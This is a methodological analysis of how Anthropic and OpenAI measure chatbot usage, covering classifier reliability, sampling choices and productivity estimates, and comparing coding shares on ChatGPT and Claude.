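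### A productivity estimate of 1.8 or 5 points

In a footnote to its January 2026 report, Anthropic gave an example of how sample size affects a result. It had previously estimated from 100,000 conversations that widespread AI use could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over the next decade. When it repeated the calculation on a million conversations, it got either 1.8 points or about 5, depending on how often a task had to appear to be counted.

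Anthropic starts by asking Claude how long each task would take a person alone and how long it would take with AI. It then combines the results using Hulten's theorem, an economic rule for estimating how improvements in individual tasks affect the whole economy:

productivity gain = the sum, over all observed tasks, of (task's share of wages) × ln(time alone ÷ time with AI)

A task that isn't in the data contributes nothing, because Anthropic assumes that its productivity doesn't change. Once a task passes the cutoff, it contributes according to its share of wages and its speedup, no matter how rarely it appears, so a task seen in 15 conversations can add as much as one seen in 15,000.

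Lowering the cutoff can admit many rare tasks at once, and their small effects on productivity can add up. For example, if a task accounts for 0.01% of wages and AI makes it ten times faster, it adds 0.01% × ln(10), or about 0.023%, to productivity. A thousand such tasks would add 23%, or about 2.3 points a year over ten years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the extra investment that Anthropic's full estimate includes.

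Anthropic's minimum of 15 conversations was 0.015% of the original sample but is only 0.0015% of the larger one, so tasks ten times rarer can meet it. That lower cutoff gives the estimate of about 5 points, and Anthropic calls the increase "mechanical". For its main result, Anthropic requires at least 200 conversations, or 0.02% of the larger sample.

Anthropic says it chose the 0.02% cutoff because it reproduces the earlier result, so the 1.8-point figure from the larger sample does not independently confirm the first estimate. The API data also gave 1.8 points with the same cutoff. This is slightly better evidence, because Anthropic chose the cutoff to fit the Claude.ai data, not the API data.

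The choice of cutoff changes the estimate more than the refinements Anthropic discusses in the main text. Including the rare tasks nearly triples the estimate. Allowing for Claude's failures lowers it from 1.8 points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API, and assuming that workers can't easily substitute one task for another lowers it to between 0.7 and 0.9.

No cutoff is obviously correct. A rare task in Claude's data may be common in the economy, and the estimate is meant to describe a future in which far more people use AI. But wrongly assigned conversations make up more of the evidence for rare tasks, and Claude's time estimates for them rest on only a few transcripts. Anyone who tracks the estimate over time should at least keep the cutoff fixed as a percentage of the sample. Otherwise, estimated productivity growth could rise just because a company analysed more conversations.

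### Small changes in the primitives

Anthropic's significance tests for the primitives account only for sampling error, and with samples of a million conversations, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The least significant result, for the time a person would need to do a task alone, was still significant at the 5% level. The tests would support a claim about behaviour if the same model and prompts had classified both samples, but Anthropic doesn't name the classifier used for the February sample in the main text or footnotes of the March 2026 report.

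The table compares each change with a shift in classification that would be large enough to cause it. The averages come from Business Data Solutions.

| Primitive | November 2025 | February 2026 | Classifier shift that would produce the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education needed to understand the prompt | 12.21 | 11.92 | Scoring 29 in every 100 prompts one year lower |
| AI autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.41 | Scoring about 1 in 40 conversations one step higher |
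| Time for a person alone | 185.5 minutes | 183.8 minutes | Making estimates 1% shorter |
| Time for a person with AI | 15.4 minutes | 14.3 minutes | Making estimates 7% shorter |
| Tasks the person couldn't do alone | 12.09% | 12.24% | Changing the answer in 15 of every 10,000 conversations |

Two different models would probably disagree enough to produce the smallest of these shifts. The changes in autonomy, time alone and tasks beyond the person's ability are therefore weak evidence that people's behaviour changed, even though they are statistically significant.

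The fall in the education level of prompts is more substantial, and the mix of users could explain part of it. In February, prompts from newer users required an average of 11.5 years of education, compared with 12.3 for long-standing users. If newer users' share of conversations had risen by 20 percentage points since November, the overall average would have fallen by about 0.16 years, roughly half of the reported change, even if nobody's prompts had changed. Such a shift would fit Anthropic's account of an increasingly casual user base.

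The average wage of the tasks on Claude.ai also fell, from $49.30 an hour in the first sample to $48.90 in August, $48.30 in November and $47.90 in February. Anthropic gives each task the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it, using government data from May 2024. If it used the same wages for every sample, as seems likely, the fall comes entirely from changes in the mix of task labels. In the API, the average hardly moved, from $50.50 to $50.40 and then $50.70.

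Anthropic says the Claude.ai decline is mostly due to a rise in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, along with a drop in coding. If each such question matched a task that pays $20 an hour (an invented figure), adding just 14 for every 1,000 existing conversations would lower the average from $48.30 to $47.90, even if the work people were already bringing to Claude stayed as valuable as before.

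The February window was also the week of the Super Bowl and the opening of the Winter Olympics, so some of the extra sports questions may have disappeared by March. Averaging wages only over conversations classified as work would remove most of this effect and better show whether Claude was spreading to lower-paid jobs.

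## How did OpenAI measure fourteen months of ChatGPT use with one method?

After the fourteen months ended, OpenAI classified the whole archive with one set of models and prompts. Differences between dates in its study therefore can't come from a change of classifier, as they can in Anthropic's series. They can still come from gaps in the archive, or from a classifier that works better on some months' conversations than on others. The labels also vary a lot in quality. Human raters mostly agreed with the model about whether a message was for work, but they hardly agreed with it about whether the user was satisfied.

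### What OpenAI sampled and what it left out

Chatterji and colleagues used different data for different questions.

| Data | Size | Dates | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message counts | Every message on the consumer plans | November 2022 to September 2025 | Growth of ChatGPT |
| Main sample | About 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 | Trends in work use, topic and intent |
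| Occupation sample, by conversation | 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users | 15 May 2024 to 31 July 2025 | Differences by education and occupation |
| Occupation sample, by user | Up to six messages from each of those users | 15 May 2024 to 31 July 2025 | Differences by education and occupation |

The trends in what people ask for come from the main sample, which covers thirteen and a half months across fourteen calendar months. The paper sometimes gives its latest shares as July 2025 figures, although this sample ends in June. The 1.5 million conversations in OpenAI's announcement are closer to the size of the larger occupation sample than to that of the main sample.

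All the samples exclude company and university plans, people who gave their age as under 18, people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and banned or deactivated accounts. The main sample also excludes deleted conversations and messages from people who weren't logged in. OpenAI has allowed logged-out use since April 2024, but its dataset contains those messages only from March 2025. Including them would have added a new group of users partway through the series, so Chatterji and colleagues left them out for the whole period.

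Deletions are harder to deal with, because users have had more time to delete older conversations. As an invented example, suppose that 55% of messages in June 2024 were unrelated to work, and that people had deleted 10% of those messages but only 2% of their work messages before OpenAI drew its sample. Non-work messages would then make up 53% of the messages that remained. If hardly anyone had yet deleted anything from June 2025, non-work use would appear to rise by 2 points even if the true share had stayed at 55%. The bias would be smaller if most people who delete a conversation do so within days, since old and new months would then lose similar shares of their messages. Chatterji and colleagues don't report how many conversations the exclusions removed from each month.

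Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and took one message from each, so a long conversation was no more likely to be selected than a short one. If ten conversations about recipes had two user messages each and one about coding had twenty, coding would account for half of the messages but only one in eleven of the sampled ones. The paper describes weights for the number of messages sent each day but none for conversation length, so the percentages it calls shares of messages are closer to shares of conversations. If coding conversations grew longer but not more numerous, coding's published share wouldn't rise.

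The daily weights correct for changes in the sampling rate. Chatterji and colleagues drew their sample from a table that already held only a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and the fraction it held varied over time. If the table held one conversation in 1,000 in autumn and one in 500 in spring, an unweighted average would count spring twice as heavily as it should. The researchers therefore weighted each day in proportion to the messages people sent. The weights don't correct for which of a day's conversations entered the table. The paper doesn't list the sampling rates.

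In the notes to Signals, the ongoing series that grew out of the study, OpenAI describes a similar correction for changes in its logging system. It calls the effect minor and says no day's weight within a month exceeds 1.5.

The main sample also covers every part of the year, so Chatterji and colleagues can compare June with June, when similar numbers of students are on holiday. Anthropic, which used one-week samples, had to compare November with February.

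### Five classifiers

An internal OpenAI tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details from the messages. A language model then labelled each sampled message in five ways.

| Classifier | Choices | Model | Text provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Likely part of work, or not | gpt-5-mini | The message and up to 10 earlier ones |
| Topic | 24 detailed topics, in 7 broad groups | gpt-5-mini | Same |
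| Intent | Asking, Doing or Expressing | gpt-5-mini | Same |
| Work activity | 332 O\*NET activities, in 41 broad groups, or "unclear" | gpt-5-mini | Same |
| Interaction quality | Good, Bad or Unknown | gpt-5 | Same, plus the next two messages |

Many requests make no sense without the messages before them. In the paper's example, a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers, then types only "10 more". The researchers cut each message to 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make a model's labels less consistent. They published the prompts for every classifier except interaction quality, shortening only the list of O\*NET activities.

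The intent classifier labels a message Asking if the user wants information or advice, and Doing if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. If the user wants neither, as in "I had an awesome day", the label is Expressing.

The model chose a detailed topic, and the researchers added these up into broad groups:

| Broad topic | Detailed topics |
|---|---|
| Writing | Editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
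| Practical Guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Seeking Information | Specific facts; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
| Technical Help | Programming; mathematical calculation; data analysis |
| Multimedia | Creating images; analysing images; other media |
| Self-Expression | Greetings and chat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play |
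| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

Labels that differ on the narrow topic can still agree on the broad group. Take the nursery owner who asked for an email to her supplier and then wanted it "shorter, and less angry". If OpenAI's sample contained her first message, the model would probably label the topic personal writing, but if the sample contained her second, the model might choose editing. Both topics belong to Writing, and both messages would count as work and as Doing. Her conversation is therefore easy to place in OpenAI's broad categories, though Anthropic's method could class it as either automation or augmentation.

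Other conversations are hard to classify with OpenAI's categories but easy with Anthropic's. Chatterji and colleagues say that Seeking Information covers facts that should be the same for everybody, while Practical Guidance is tailored to the user. But the prompt gives "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which counts as Practical Guidance. It gives "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a specific fact, which counts as Seeking Information. Neither answer needs tailoring, so a model has little basis for dividing thousands of similar questions between the two groups.

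The grouping also affects a finding about writing. Chatterji and colleagues report that in about two-thirds of Writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to modify text they supplied, but this total includes "argument or summary generation". The prompt defines that topic as arguments or summaries on subjects the user has *not* provided in detail, and gives the example of a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln. Those requests are for new text, so the true proportion is probably lower.

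### Why the classifier can't have changed between dates

Chatterji and colleagues name one model for each classifier and describe no change of model or prompt during the period. The dates make a change very unlikely. According to the paper's timeline, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after the last sampled message, and the paper is dated 15 September. OpenAI staff may have had the models somewhat earlier, but they couldn't have used them to label messages as people sent them in May 2024, so they must have labeled the older messages later.

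With one classifier throughout, much of its error cancels when readers compare two months, provided that it is about equally accurate on old and new conversations. That may not hold. Suppose that 45% of messages are for work in both years. In the first year, people explain themselves ("I'm a paralegal and my boss needs a summary of this contract"), and the classifier catches 90% of the work messages. A year later they have learned that ChatGPT doesn't need the background, so they paste the contract and type "summarise". With less evidence of a job, the classifier catches only 80%. If it also mislabels 5% of personal messages as work in both years, the reported work share falls from 43% to 39%, though people are doing as much work as before. (These figures are invented too.)

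New features can have a similar effect. ChatGPT gained new image generation in March 2025, and a short request attached to a picture may give a text classifier less information than a typed paragraph. The limits of 10 earlier messages and 5,000 characters could also matter more if conversations grew longer, because the model may not receive an early sentence that reveals the purpose.

Checking messages from several months by hand would show whether accuracy drifted. Chatterji and colleagues didn't do this with ChatGPT conversations because they had decided that nobody would read them.

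### How well the labels matched human judgement

They instead tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. *WildFeedback*, a paper that also uses the collection, says WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats (*WildFeedback*, 2024). WildChat's million conversations span many languages, and most have only one turn.

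OpenAI's in-house raters labelled 149 messages to test most of the classifiers and 100 to test the classification of work activities. The researchers had used 46 other messages to choose the prompts and models, so they weren't testing the classifiers on the same messages they had used to tune them.

The paper measures agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

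If two raters agree on 90% of messages and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Classifier | Messages | Raters | Between two humans, on average | Model against the humans' most common label (95% range) | Known bias in the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 149 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) | Little |
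| Intent | 149 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) | Too much Doing |
| Broad topic | 149 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) | Too much Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other; too little Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression |
| Work activity, detailed | 100 | 2 | 0.37 | – | Not reported |
| Work activity, broad | 100 | 2 | 0.36 | – | Not reported |
| Interaction quality | 149 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) | Too little Bad |

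The model agrees with the human raters about as well as they agree with each other. When the paper counts the model as one more rater, agreement on work goes from 0.66 among the humans to 0.68, and agreement on intent from 0.60 to 0.63. This is a fairer comparison than the model's 0.83 against the humans' 0.66, because the 0.83 measures agreement with the most common of three human labels. Taking the most common label removes some individual slips, so a fourth human would probably also agree with it more often than two individuals agree with each other.

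For the work activities, the paper's text and table of results give different figures. The figures above are from the table. The text puts agreement between the two humans at 0.27, and gives 0.40 instead of 0.47 for the broad activities with the model included as a rater. All these values are low enough that the discrepancy hardly matters.

To save the raters from reading long conversations, the researchers gave them the sampled message and a one-sentence summary of what came before, written by a language model. The researchers prompted the model to state the user's intent in the last message, with examples such as "User is asking for help fixing python databricks error." This weakens the check, because the raters started from a model's interpretation of the request they were supposed to judge independently. If the summary contained the same mistake as the classifier's label, the raters could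 have repeated it, and the agreement would look better than it should. The paper doesn't report a test without the summaries. Since most WildChat conversations are short, the problem may have affected only a minority of the messages.

The age of the test data is a bigger problem for trends. *WildFeedback*, a paper from August 2024, used the collection, and Chatterji and colleagues cite the same million-conversation edition. The test messages were therefore written before the study period or in its first few months. The check is weak evidence of how well gpt-5-mini labels messages from 2025, and it can't show whether the model's accuracy changed.

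*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), an outside study with almost the same title, offers some support. It used a language model to sort whole conversations into work, coursework and personal use. One author then labelled 194 of them without seeing the model's answers, and the labels matched 88% of the time (kappa 0.82), ranging from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. This suggests that language models can tell work from other uses fairly reliably in several countries, but it doesn't validate OpenAI's prompt. The study used its own categories and dropped a few ambiguous conversations, which makes any classifier look better.

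The same study found that its classifier labeled too many messages as Expressing, because people who wanted an answer or a piece of work had also said something about themselves. OpenAI's intent classifier might have the same problem.

### Which labels can support a trend?

Kappa gives a rough idea of how much of a real change will appear in the published figures. If a classifier has two equally common categories and makes the same proportion of mistakes in each, kappa equals the classifier's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, the factor that shrinks a true change in the formula from the first section. At 0.83, a real change of 10 points in work use would appear as about 8 points, and at either end of the 95% range it would appear as about 7 or 9. The direction would be right and the size a little too small. (This treats the raters' most common label as correct.)

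The work classifier is therefore accurate enough to detect a trend of several points, provided its accuracy didn't drift much. The intent classifier is nearly as good. Most of its errors confuse Asking with Doing, and because it chooses Doing too often, Chatterji and colleagues argue that the high share of Asking is unlikely to be an artefact. That is a reasonable argument about the share, but the growth of Asking could still be an artefact, though only if the bias toward Doing weakened over the year. There is no evidence that it did, but the validation couldn't have detected such a change.

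Broad topics need more care. The most common confusion is between Practical Guidance and Seeking Information, as the examples in the prompt would suggest. Their combined share is a more reliable series than either share alone, because a question about black holes counts toward the total whichever of the two labels it gets. Writing isn't among the topics with a reported bias, so its trend is probably more reliable than the trend in Seeking Information.

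The raters tested only the seven broad topics, so the figures for detailed topics are less certain. Chatterji and colleagues report that programming makes up 4.2% of messages. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of all other messages as programming, nearly a quarter of that 4.2% would be mistakes. A sample of 149 messages can't rule this out. If its mix of topics matched ChatGPT's, it would contain about six messages on programming.

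The O\*NET classifications are too unreliable to support a trend in any single activity. In the paper's example, two raters label the same request for a short story differently, one as "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and the other as "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes". Combining activities into broad groups helps with writing but not here, because these two activities belong to different groups. This may be why agreement was no better on the 41 broad groups than on the 332 detailed activities. OpenAI has since released a much larger dataset of this kind, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). Unless its classifier is much better than the one tested in 2025, small changes in one activity in one country are weak evidence of a trend.

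The interaction-quality classifier is the weakest. The researchers kept it because they think the low agreement mostly reflects how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. They also compared its labels with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in about 60,000 ChatGPT exchanges. The user's next message was far more likely to be labeled Good after a thumbs-up, but Good and Bad were about equally likely after a thumbs-down. The classifier therefore detects some satisfaction but doesn't reliably detect dissatisfaction. A falling share of Bad interactions could mean that people were happier, or that they complained less openly.

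That comparison is still the only check that uses real ChatGPT data from across the period, June 2024 to June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues report only its combined results. Splitting them by month would have shown, for at least one classifier, whether accuracy drifted, without anyone having to read a message.

### What it costs to sort an archive

To apply one classifier to fourteen months of conversations, a company has to keep at least a sample of them until the period ends. The oldest messages in the study were almost 15 months old when GPT-5 launched. With its method, Anthropic has to keep the text only until it finishes the current report. Even its rerun of the August 2025 sample didn't require old conversations, because Anthropic applied an old model to new ones.

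OpenAI seems to have kept its sample for much longer than the first study needed. The first version of Signals, in February 2026, used 100,000 messages a month going back to July 2024. By October 2026 OpenAI had raised this to a million a month and revised the earlier months to match, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Unless OpenAI had labelled the extra messages earlier, it must still have held text from July 2024 more than two years later. The paper doesn't give a retention period.

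Keeping text for longer means a leak could expose more of it, and more people will have shared something they later regret. OpenAI's safeguards reduce those risks but also make the results harder to check. No one on the team could read a ChatGPT message, so they had to validate the classifiers on conversations with a different chatbot. Anthropic's researchers could check labels on Claude conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Those conversations probably aren't typical either, but they came from the product being studied.

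The first study was also slow, with figures for May 2024 appearing 16 months later, whereas Anthropic has usually published within a few weeks of taking a sample. The delay comes mainly from waiting for a good classifier and a long enough period of data. Once both exist, figures for new months can follow quickly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) had figures for September 2026 by 26 October.

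To keep those months comparable, OpenAI has to either keep using the old classifier or reclassify every month. In February 2026, it was still using gpt-5-mini for Signals, with the prompts from the 2025 paper. A fixed classifier becomes outdated as people find new uses for ChatGPT, because a prompt written in 2025 has no category for a use that appears in 2027. Anthropic can adopt a better model or add a category for each report, but it can't compare the results directly with earlier reports unless it also runs the old classifier on the new sample. OpenAI could make the same changes and use its archive to reclassify every month back to July 2024.

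## Do the ChatGPT trends hold, and can they be compared with Claude's?

The main trends in OpenAI's 2025 study are probably too large to be explained by classifier error. The non-work share of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans rose from 53% to 73% in a year, and work's share kept falling until at least December 2025. The fall in technical help doesn't show that people were coding less, because OpenAI left its coding tools out of the sample. Few of the study's percentages can be compared directly with Anthropic's. The gap in coding is smaller than it looks, but people still use Claude for coding much more than they use ChatGPT for it.

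The table gives the shares that Chatterji and colleagues published for mid-2024 and mid-2025. For topics and intents, the last column shows each share multiplied by total daily messages, which grew from 451 million to 2,627 million. A tilde marks an approximate figure.

| Category | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Messages a day, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for work | 53% | 73% | 238 → 1,911 |
| For work | 47% | 27% | 213 → 716 |
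| Writing | 36% | 24% | ~160 → ~630 |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | ~60 → ~630 |
| Practical Guidance | ~29% | ~29% | ~130 → ~760 |
| Technical Help | 12% | ~5% | ~54 → ~130 |
| Multimedia | 2% | Just over 7% | ~9 → ~190 |
| Asking | ~46% | 51.6% | ~210 → ~1,360 |
| Doing | ~46% | 34.6% | ~210 → ~910 |
| Expressing | Just under 8% | 13.8% | ~35 → ~360 |

Every category grew, including those whose share fell. Writing lost a third of its share while the number of writing messages roughly quadrupled. (The counts for topics and intents are rough, because the sample gives long and short conversations equal weight and the message totals don't.)

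### Did people stop using ChatGPT for work?

People sent more than three times as many work messages in June 2025 as a year earlier, but eight times as many non-work messages, so work's share of the total fell.

The classifier would have had to get far worse to create this change by itself. Suppose that in 2024 it caught 90% of work messages and wrongly labeled 5% of the others as work. A true work share of 49% would then appear as 47%. For the same 49% to appear as 27% a year later, the classifier would have had to catch only half of the work messages. Deletions are an equally unlikely cause. Before OpenAI drew the sample, people would have had to delete nearly 60% of their non-work messages from June 2024 and none of their work messages.

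The exclusion of company plans matters more. If an employer buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff, their work messages leave the sample, while their personal ones may stay. For work to have kept its 47% share across all plans, company plans would have needed about 980 million work messages a day by June 2025 (1,911 × 47/53 − 716), assuming they had hardly any a year earlier. That is more than the 716 million on individual plans. OpenAI doesn't give the volume on company plans in the study, so a smaller shift of work messages to those plans could still account for part of the fall in work's share.

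New users didn't cause the trend either. Chatterji and colleagues compared all users with those who had joined by the end of June 2024, and found that the non-work share rose almost identically in both groups. Later arrivals used ChatGPT less for work, but not by enough to change the overall trend. The non-work share also rose in every age group.

This evidence is weaker on whether individuals changed their habits. For example, two people might join in 2023. An accountant sends 10 work messages a day throughout, while a student goes from 10 personal messages a day to 40. Work falls from 50% to 20% of their combined messages, although neither uses ChatGPT for anything new. If some people moved to company accounts, that would also look like a change within the group, because they had joined at the same time as those who stayed.

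The starting point may also have been unusual. The main sample begins on 15 May 2024, two days after OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o, then its newest model. Some of the growth in personal use could have come from free users finding more to do with a better product. That would be a real change in behaviour, but the growth might not continue at the same rate.

### Writing, information and the balance of asking and doing

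A rough test also suggests that classifier error alone doesn't explain the topic and intent trends. If people had asked for the same things in both years, the classifier would have had to start giving other labels to a third of Writing messages, a quarter of Doing messages and more than half of Technical Help messages to produce these trends.

Because the classifier often confuses Seeking Information with Practical Guidance, their combined share is a safer measure than Seeking Information alone. The combined share rose from 43% to 53% of messages, so requests for information and advice became a larger part of ChatGPT use. It is less certain how much each category contributed to the 10-point rise.

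The timing is good evidence that OpenAI's new image generation raised Multimedia's share, which spiked in April 2025, just after the release, and then settled above its old level. Chatterji and colleagues describe information seeking as a close substitute for web search, but their timeline of product launches omits ChatGPT's own search feature, so readers can't use it to check whether that feature increased information seeking.

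Several of these trends partly reflect the same shift from work to non-work use. People ask for writing, finished tasks and technical help more often at work, so all three lose share when non-work use grows faster. The table estimates this effect by multiplying the difference in each category's share between work and non-work messages by the 20-point shift toward non-work use.

| Category | Share of work messages | Share of non-work messages | Fall caused by the shift | Whole fall |
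|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | ~18% | ~4 points | 12 points |
| Doing | 56% | ~30% | ~5 points | ~11 points |
| Technical Help | 18% | ~7% | ~2 points | ~7 points |

(The Writing shares are for mid-2025, the Doing shares cover the whole study, and the Technical Help shares are for mid-2024. The non-work shares follow from the published totals.)

The growth of non-work use therefore accounts for nearly half of the fall in Doing. The rest of that fall, and most of the fall in Writing and Technical Help, happened within work messages, within non-work messages, or both.

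### Less coding, or coding somewhere else?

Technical Help fell from 12% to about 5% of all messages, and from 18% to just over 10% of work messages. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to OpenAI's API and to agents such as Codex, which writes and tests code largely by itself. The sample doesn't include usage of the API or these agents.

The number of Technical Help messages more than doubled, so there is no sign that people coded less on ChatGPT in absolute terms. The category also includes mathematical calculation and data analysis, which made up 3% and 0.4% of all messages over the whole study, compared with 4.2% for programming. Chatterji and colleagues don't give programming's share at the start and end, so part of the fall in Technical Help's share could come from maths problems.

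If migration alone explained the lower share, coding outside the chat window would have had to replace about 210 million messages a day by mid-2025, more than all the Technical Help messages left on ChatGPT. Technical Help also fell from about 7% to about 3% of non-work messages, even though people with no coding job have less reason to switch to a professional tool. Both results suggest that much of the fall occurred because people added other kinds of questions faster than technical ones.

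Migration may have become more important since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is "likely shifting technical work toward coding agents", but it gives no numbers. Anthropic publishes a coding share for its API as well as for Claude.ai. The ChatGPT trend covers only one product, so without similar figures from OpenAI, it can't show whether OpenAI's customers as a whole are coding more or less.

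### What OpenAI has published since

When OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, it said it was extending the 2025 study into a consistent time series with regular updates. It then published the update on early 2026 in May, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) in June, a report on occupations (Chin and Richmond, 2026, in *Work at the Frontier*) in July, and *From asking to doing* (2026) in August. The latest version of the data, Signals v3.0, came out in October.

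| Release | Sample | Categories | Can it extend the 2025 trends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Signals v1.0 | 100,000 messages a month, July 2024 to December 2025 | Same prompts as in 2025 | Yes, after a check of the overlapping months |
| May 2026, early-2026 update | Messages on individual plans | Work activities; prompts not given in the post | No, because it has no work or non-work percentages |
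| June 2026, adoption | Users who joined between October 2025 and May 2026 | 53 capabilities, not listed in the post | No |
| July 2026, occupations | Over 800,000 work messages from US users with known jobs | Detailed O\*NET activities | No |
| August 2026, countries | Messages on individual plans | Topics and intents as in Signals | Only for Multimedia |
| October 2026, Signals v3.0 | Messages from July 2024 to September 2026 | Topics and intents as in Signals | Yes, if the prompts are still the same |

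Signals v1.0 is the best continuation of the study. It covers July 2024 to June 2025 again, so readers can check that the two agree before using the later months. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of messages about work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025.

Two small points about the sample are unclear. The first is whether it includes accounts that never gave an age. OpenAI describes the sample as messages from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which could exclude them, while the 2025 study excluded only accounts with a declared age under 18. The Signals launch report uses the 2025 study's wording, so the rule probably didn't change. The second is whether OpenAI still takes one message from each conversation. If it does, Axios and OpenAI are both right when they describe the sample as 100,000 conversations and 100,000 messages.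 If OpenAI samples messages directly, long conversations now count for more.

To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to the Signals counts. By its formula, the typical error should be about 25 messages or fewer out of each month's 100,000. That hardly affects a global share, but it could matter for one topic in a small US state.

For the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI says only that the balance of work and non-work use continued "in line with past trends". Its account of work tasks is confusing because it says that creating written and visual materials became a smaller share of work use, but also lists content creation among the fastest-growing tasks. This could be due to overlapping O\*NET labels, which human raters also found hard to tell apart.

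The June release follows users instead of messages. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of new accounts and found that, six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is cumulative, so, like Anthropic's pooled count of occupations, it can't fall. The release uses 53 categories, compared with 24 in the 2025 study, and the post doesn't list them, so readers can't match the results to the older topics.

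Chin and Richmond found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks from another occupation and 21.8% concerned the person's own, while the rest concerned generic tasks such as writing emails. Excluding the generic messages, tasks from other occupations make up 43.5%. They describe this as AI expanding what people do at work, but the figures don't show a trend, and people may always have done some of their colleagues' tasks. The report also used O\*NET's roughly 2,000 most detailed work activities, and the 2025 raters already struggled with 332. The sample does bear on the main trend, because its users had given their job details through ChatGPT Business but sent the messages from individual accounts. Having a company account therefore doesn't move all of a person's work out of OpenAI's individual data.

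The August release's headline, "From asking to doing", is the most misleading for anyone following the series, because it suggests that Doing is replacing Asking, the reverse of the 2025 trend. OpenAI's evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it, which compares work with other use and doesn't show a change over time. In the 2025 study, that ratio was a little under two. It could rise above two even if Doing fell in both settings, for instance from 56% to 54% at work and from 30% to 25% outside it.

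OpenAI also calls Multimedia the fastest-growing use case, at 7.8% of messages. Its share was already just over 7% in mid-2025, so if the two figures are comparable, it rose by less than a percentage point over the next year. The growth OpenAI describes happened within 2026, after the company released a new image model in April.

The Signals v3.0 page doesn't list changes since v1.0 and refers readers to a separate data dictionary for the method. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has revised the earlier months. Anyone extending the trend should therefore use the whole new series instead of adding new months to the old one. OpenAI warns on the v3.0 page that the data likely underrepresent business and technical use. It publishes data on company use separately, as Enterprise Signals. Combining the two datasets would require the number of messages in each and the same categories in both.

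### Why programming is 4% on ChatGPT and over a third on Claude

Chatterji and colleagues compare their 4.2% for programming with 33% of "work-related Claude conversations", and mention in a footnote that Handa and colleagues assigned 37% to the Computer and Mathematical group. They believe the gap comes partly from different users, and add that Handa and colleagues included only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

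| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, programming, all messages | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT, Technical Help, all messages | 7.6% |
| ChatGPT, "Working with Computers", work messages | 7.7% |
| ChatGPT, Technical Help, work messages | 18%, falling to just over 10% |
| ChatGPT, Technical Help, work messages from people in computing jobs | 37% |
| Claude.ai, Computer and Mathematical, December 2024 | 37.2% |
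| Claude.ai, the same without the work screen, March 2025 | 39.6% |

The difference in categories explains a good part of the gap. Anthropic's group covers maths, data and computer support as well as programming, so OpenAI's Technical Help category is the closer match. Using that category raises the ChatGPT figure from 4.2% to 7.6%. The higher figure is probably still too low, because OpenAI's classifier finds less Technical Help than human raters do. OpenAI's topic prompt also counts questions about screensavers and wifi as how-to advice, whereas Anthropic's method would probably match them to a computing task.

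The denominator explains some of the rest, but less than it would if the "work-related" Claude conversations had all been for work. Only 77% were, even after Anthropic's screen. If 77% of ChatGPT's messages in December 2024 had also been for work, Technical Help would have made up about 12% of all ChatGPT messages, assuming that its shares of work and non-work messages were then halfway between their mid-2024 and mid-2025 values. Claude's 37% is about three times as high.

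The screen itself probably mattered little, because coding's share rose slightly instead of falling after Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic changed the classifying model at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the screen's effect. But if that effect was large, the change of model must have offset it.

The difference between messages and conversations also matters less than it seems, because OpenAI's percentages are already close to shares of conversations. Differences in which products were counted explain little of the first comparison, because both companies left out their APIs and company plans. These differences matter more for later figures, because Anthropic's 2026 category of "Claude conversations" includes Cowork, while OpenAI leaves out Codex.

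The remaining possible explanation is a difference in users, but Claude's larger share of people in computing jobs can't account for the whole gap. On ChatGPT, Technical Help made up 37% of work messages from people in computing jobs, compared with 16% for engineers and scientists and about 8% for everyone else. About 30% of those who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey had computing jobs. If people in computing jobs also sent 30% of ChatGPT's work messages, about 17% of those messages would be Technical Help (0.3 × 37 + 0.7 × 8). The share would reach 37% only if nearly all work messages came from people in computing jobs.

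So people with similar jobs probably bring more of their coding to Claude than to ChatGPT. Some may use both, choosing Claude for code and ChatGPT for other things, but neither company can detect this from its own data. These estimates are rough, because Chatterji and colleagues had usable occupation data for only about 40,000 users, and the survey took place well after their study.

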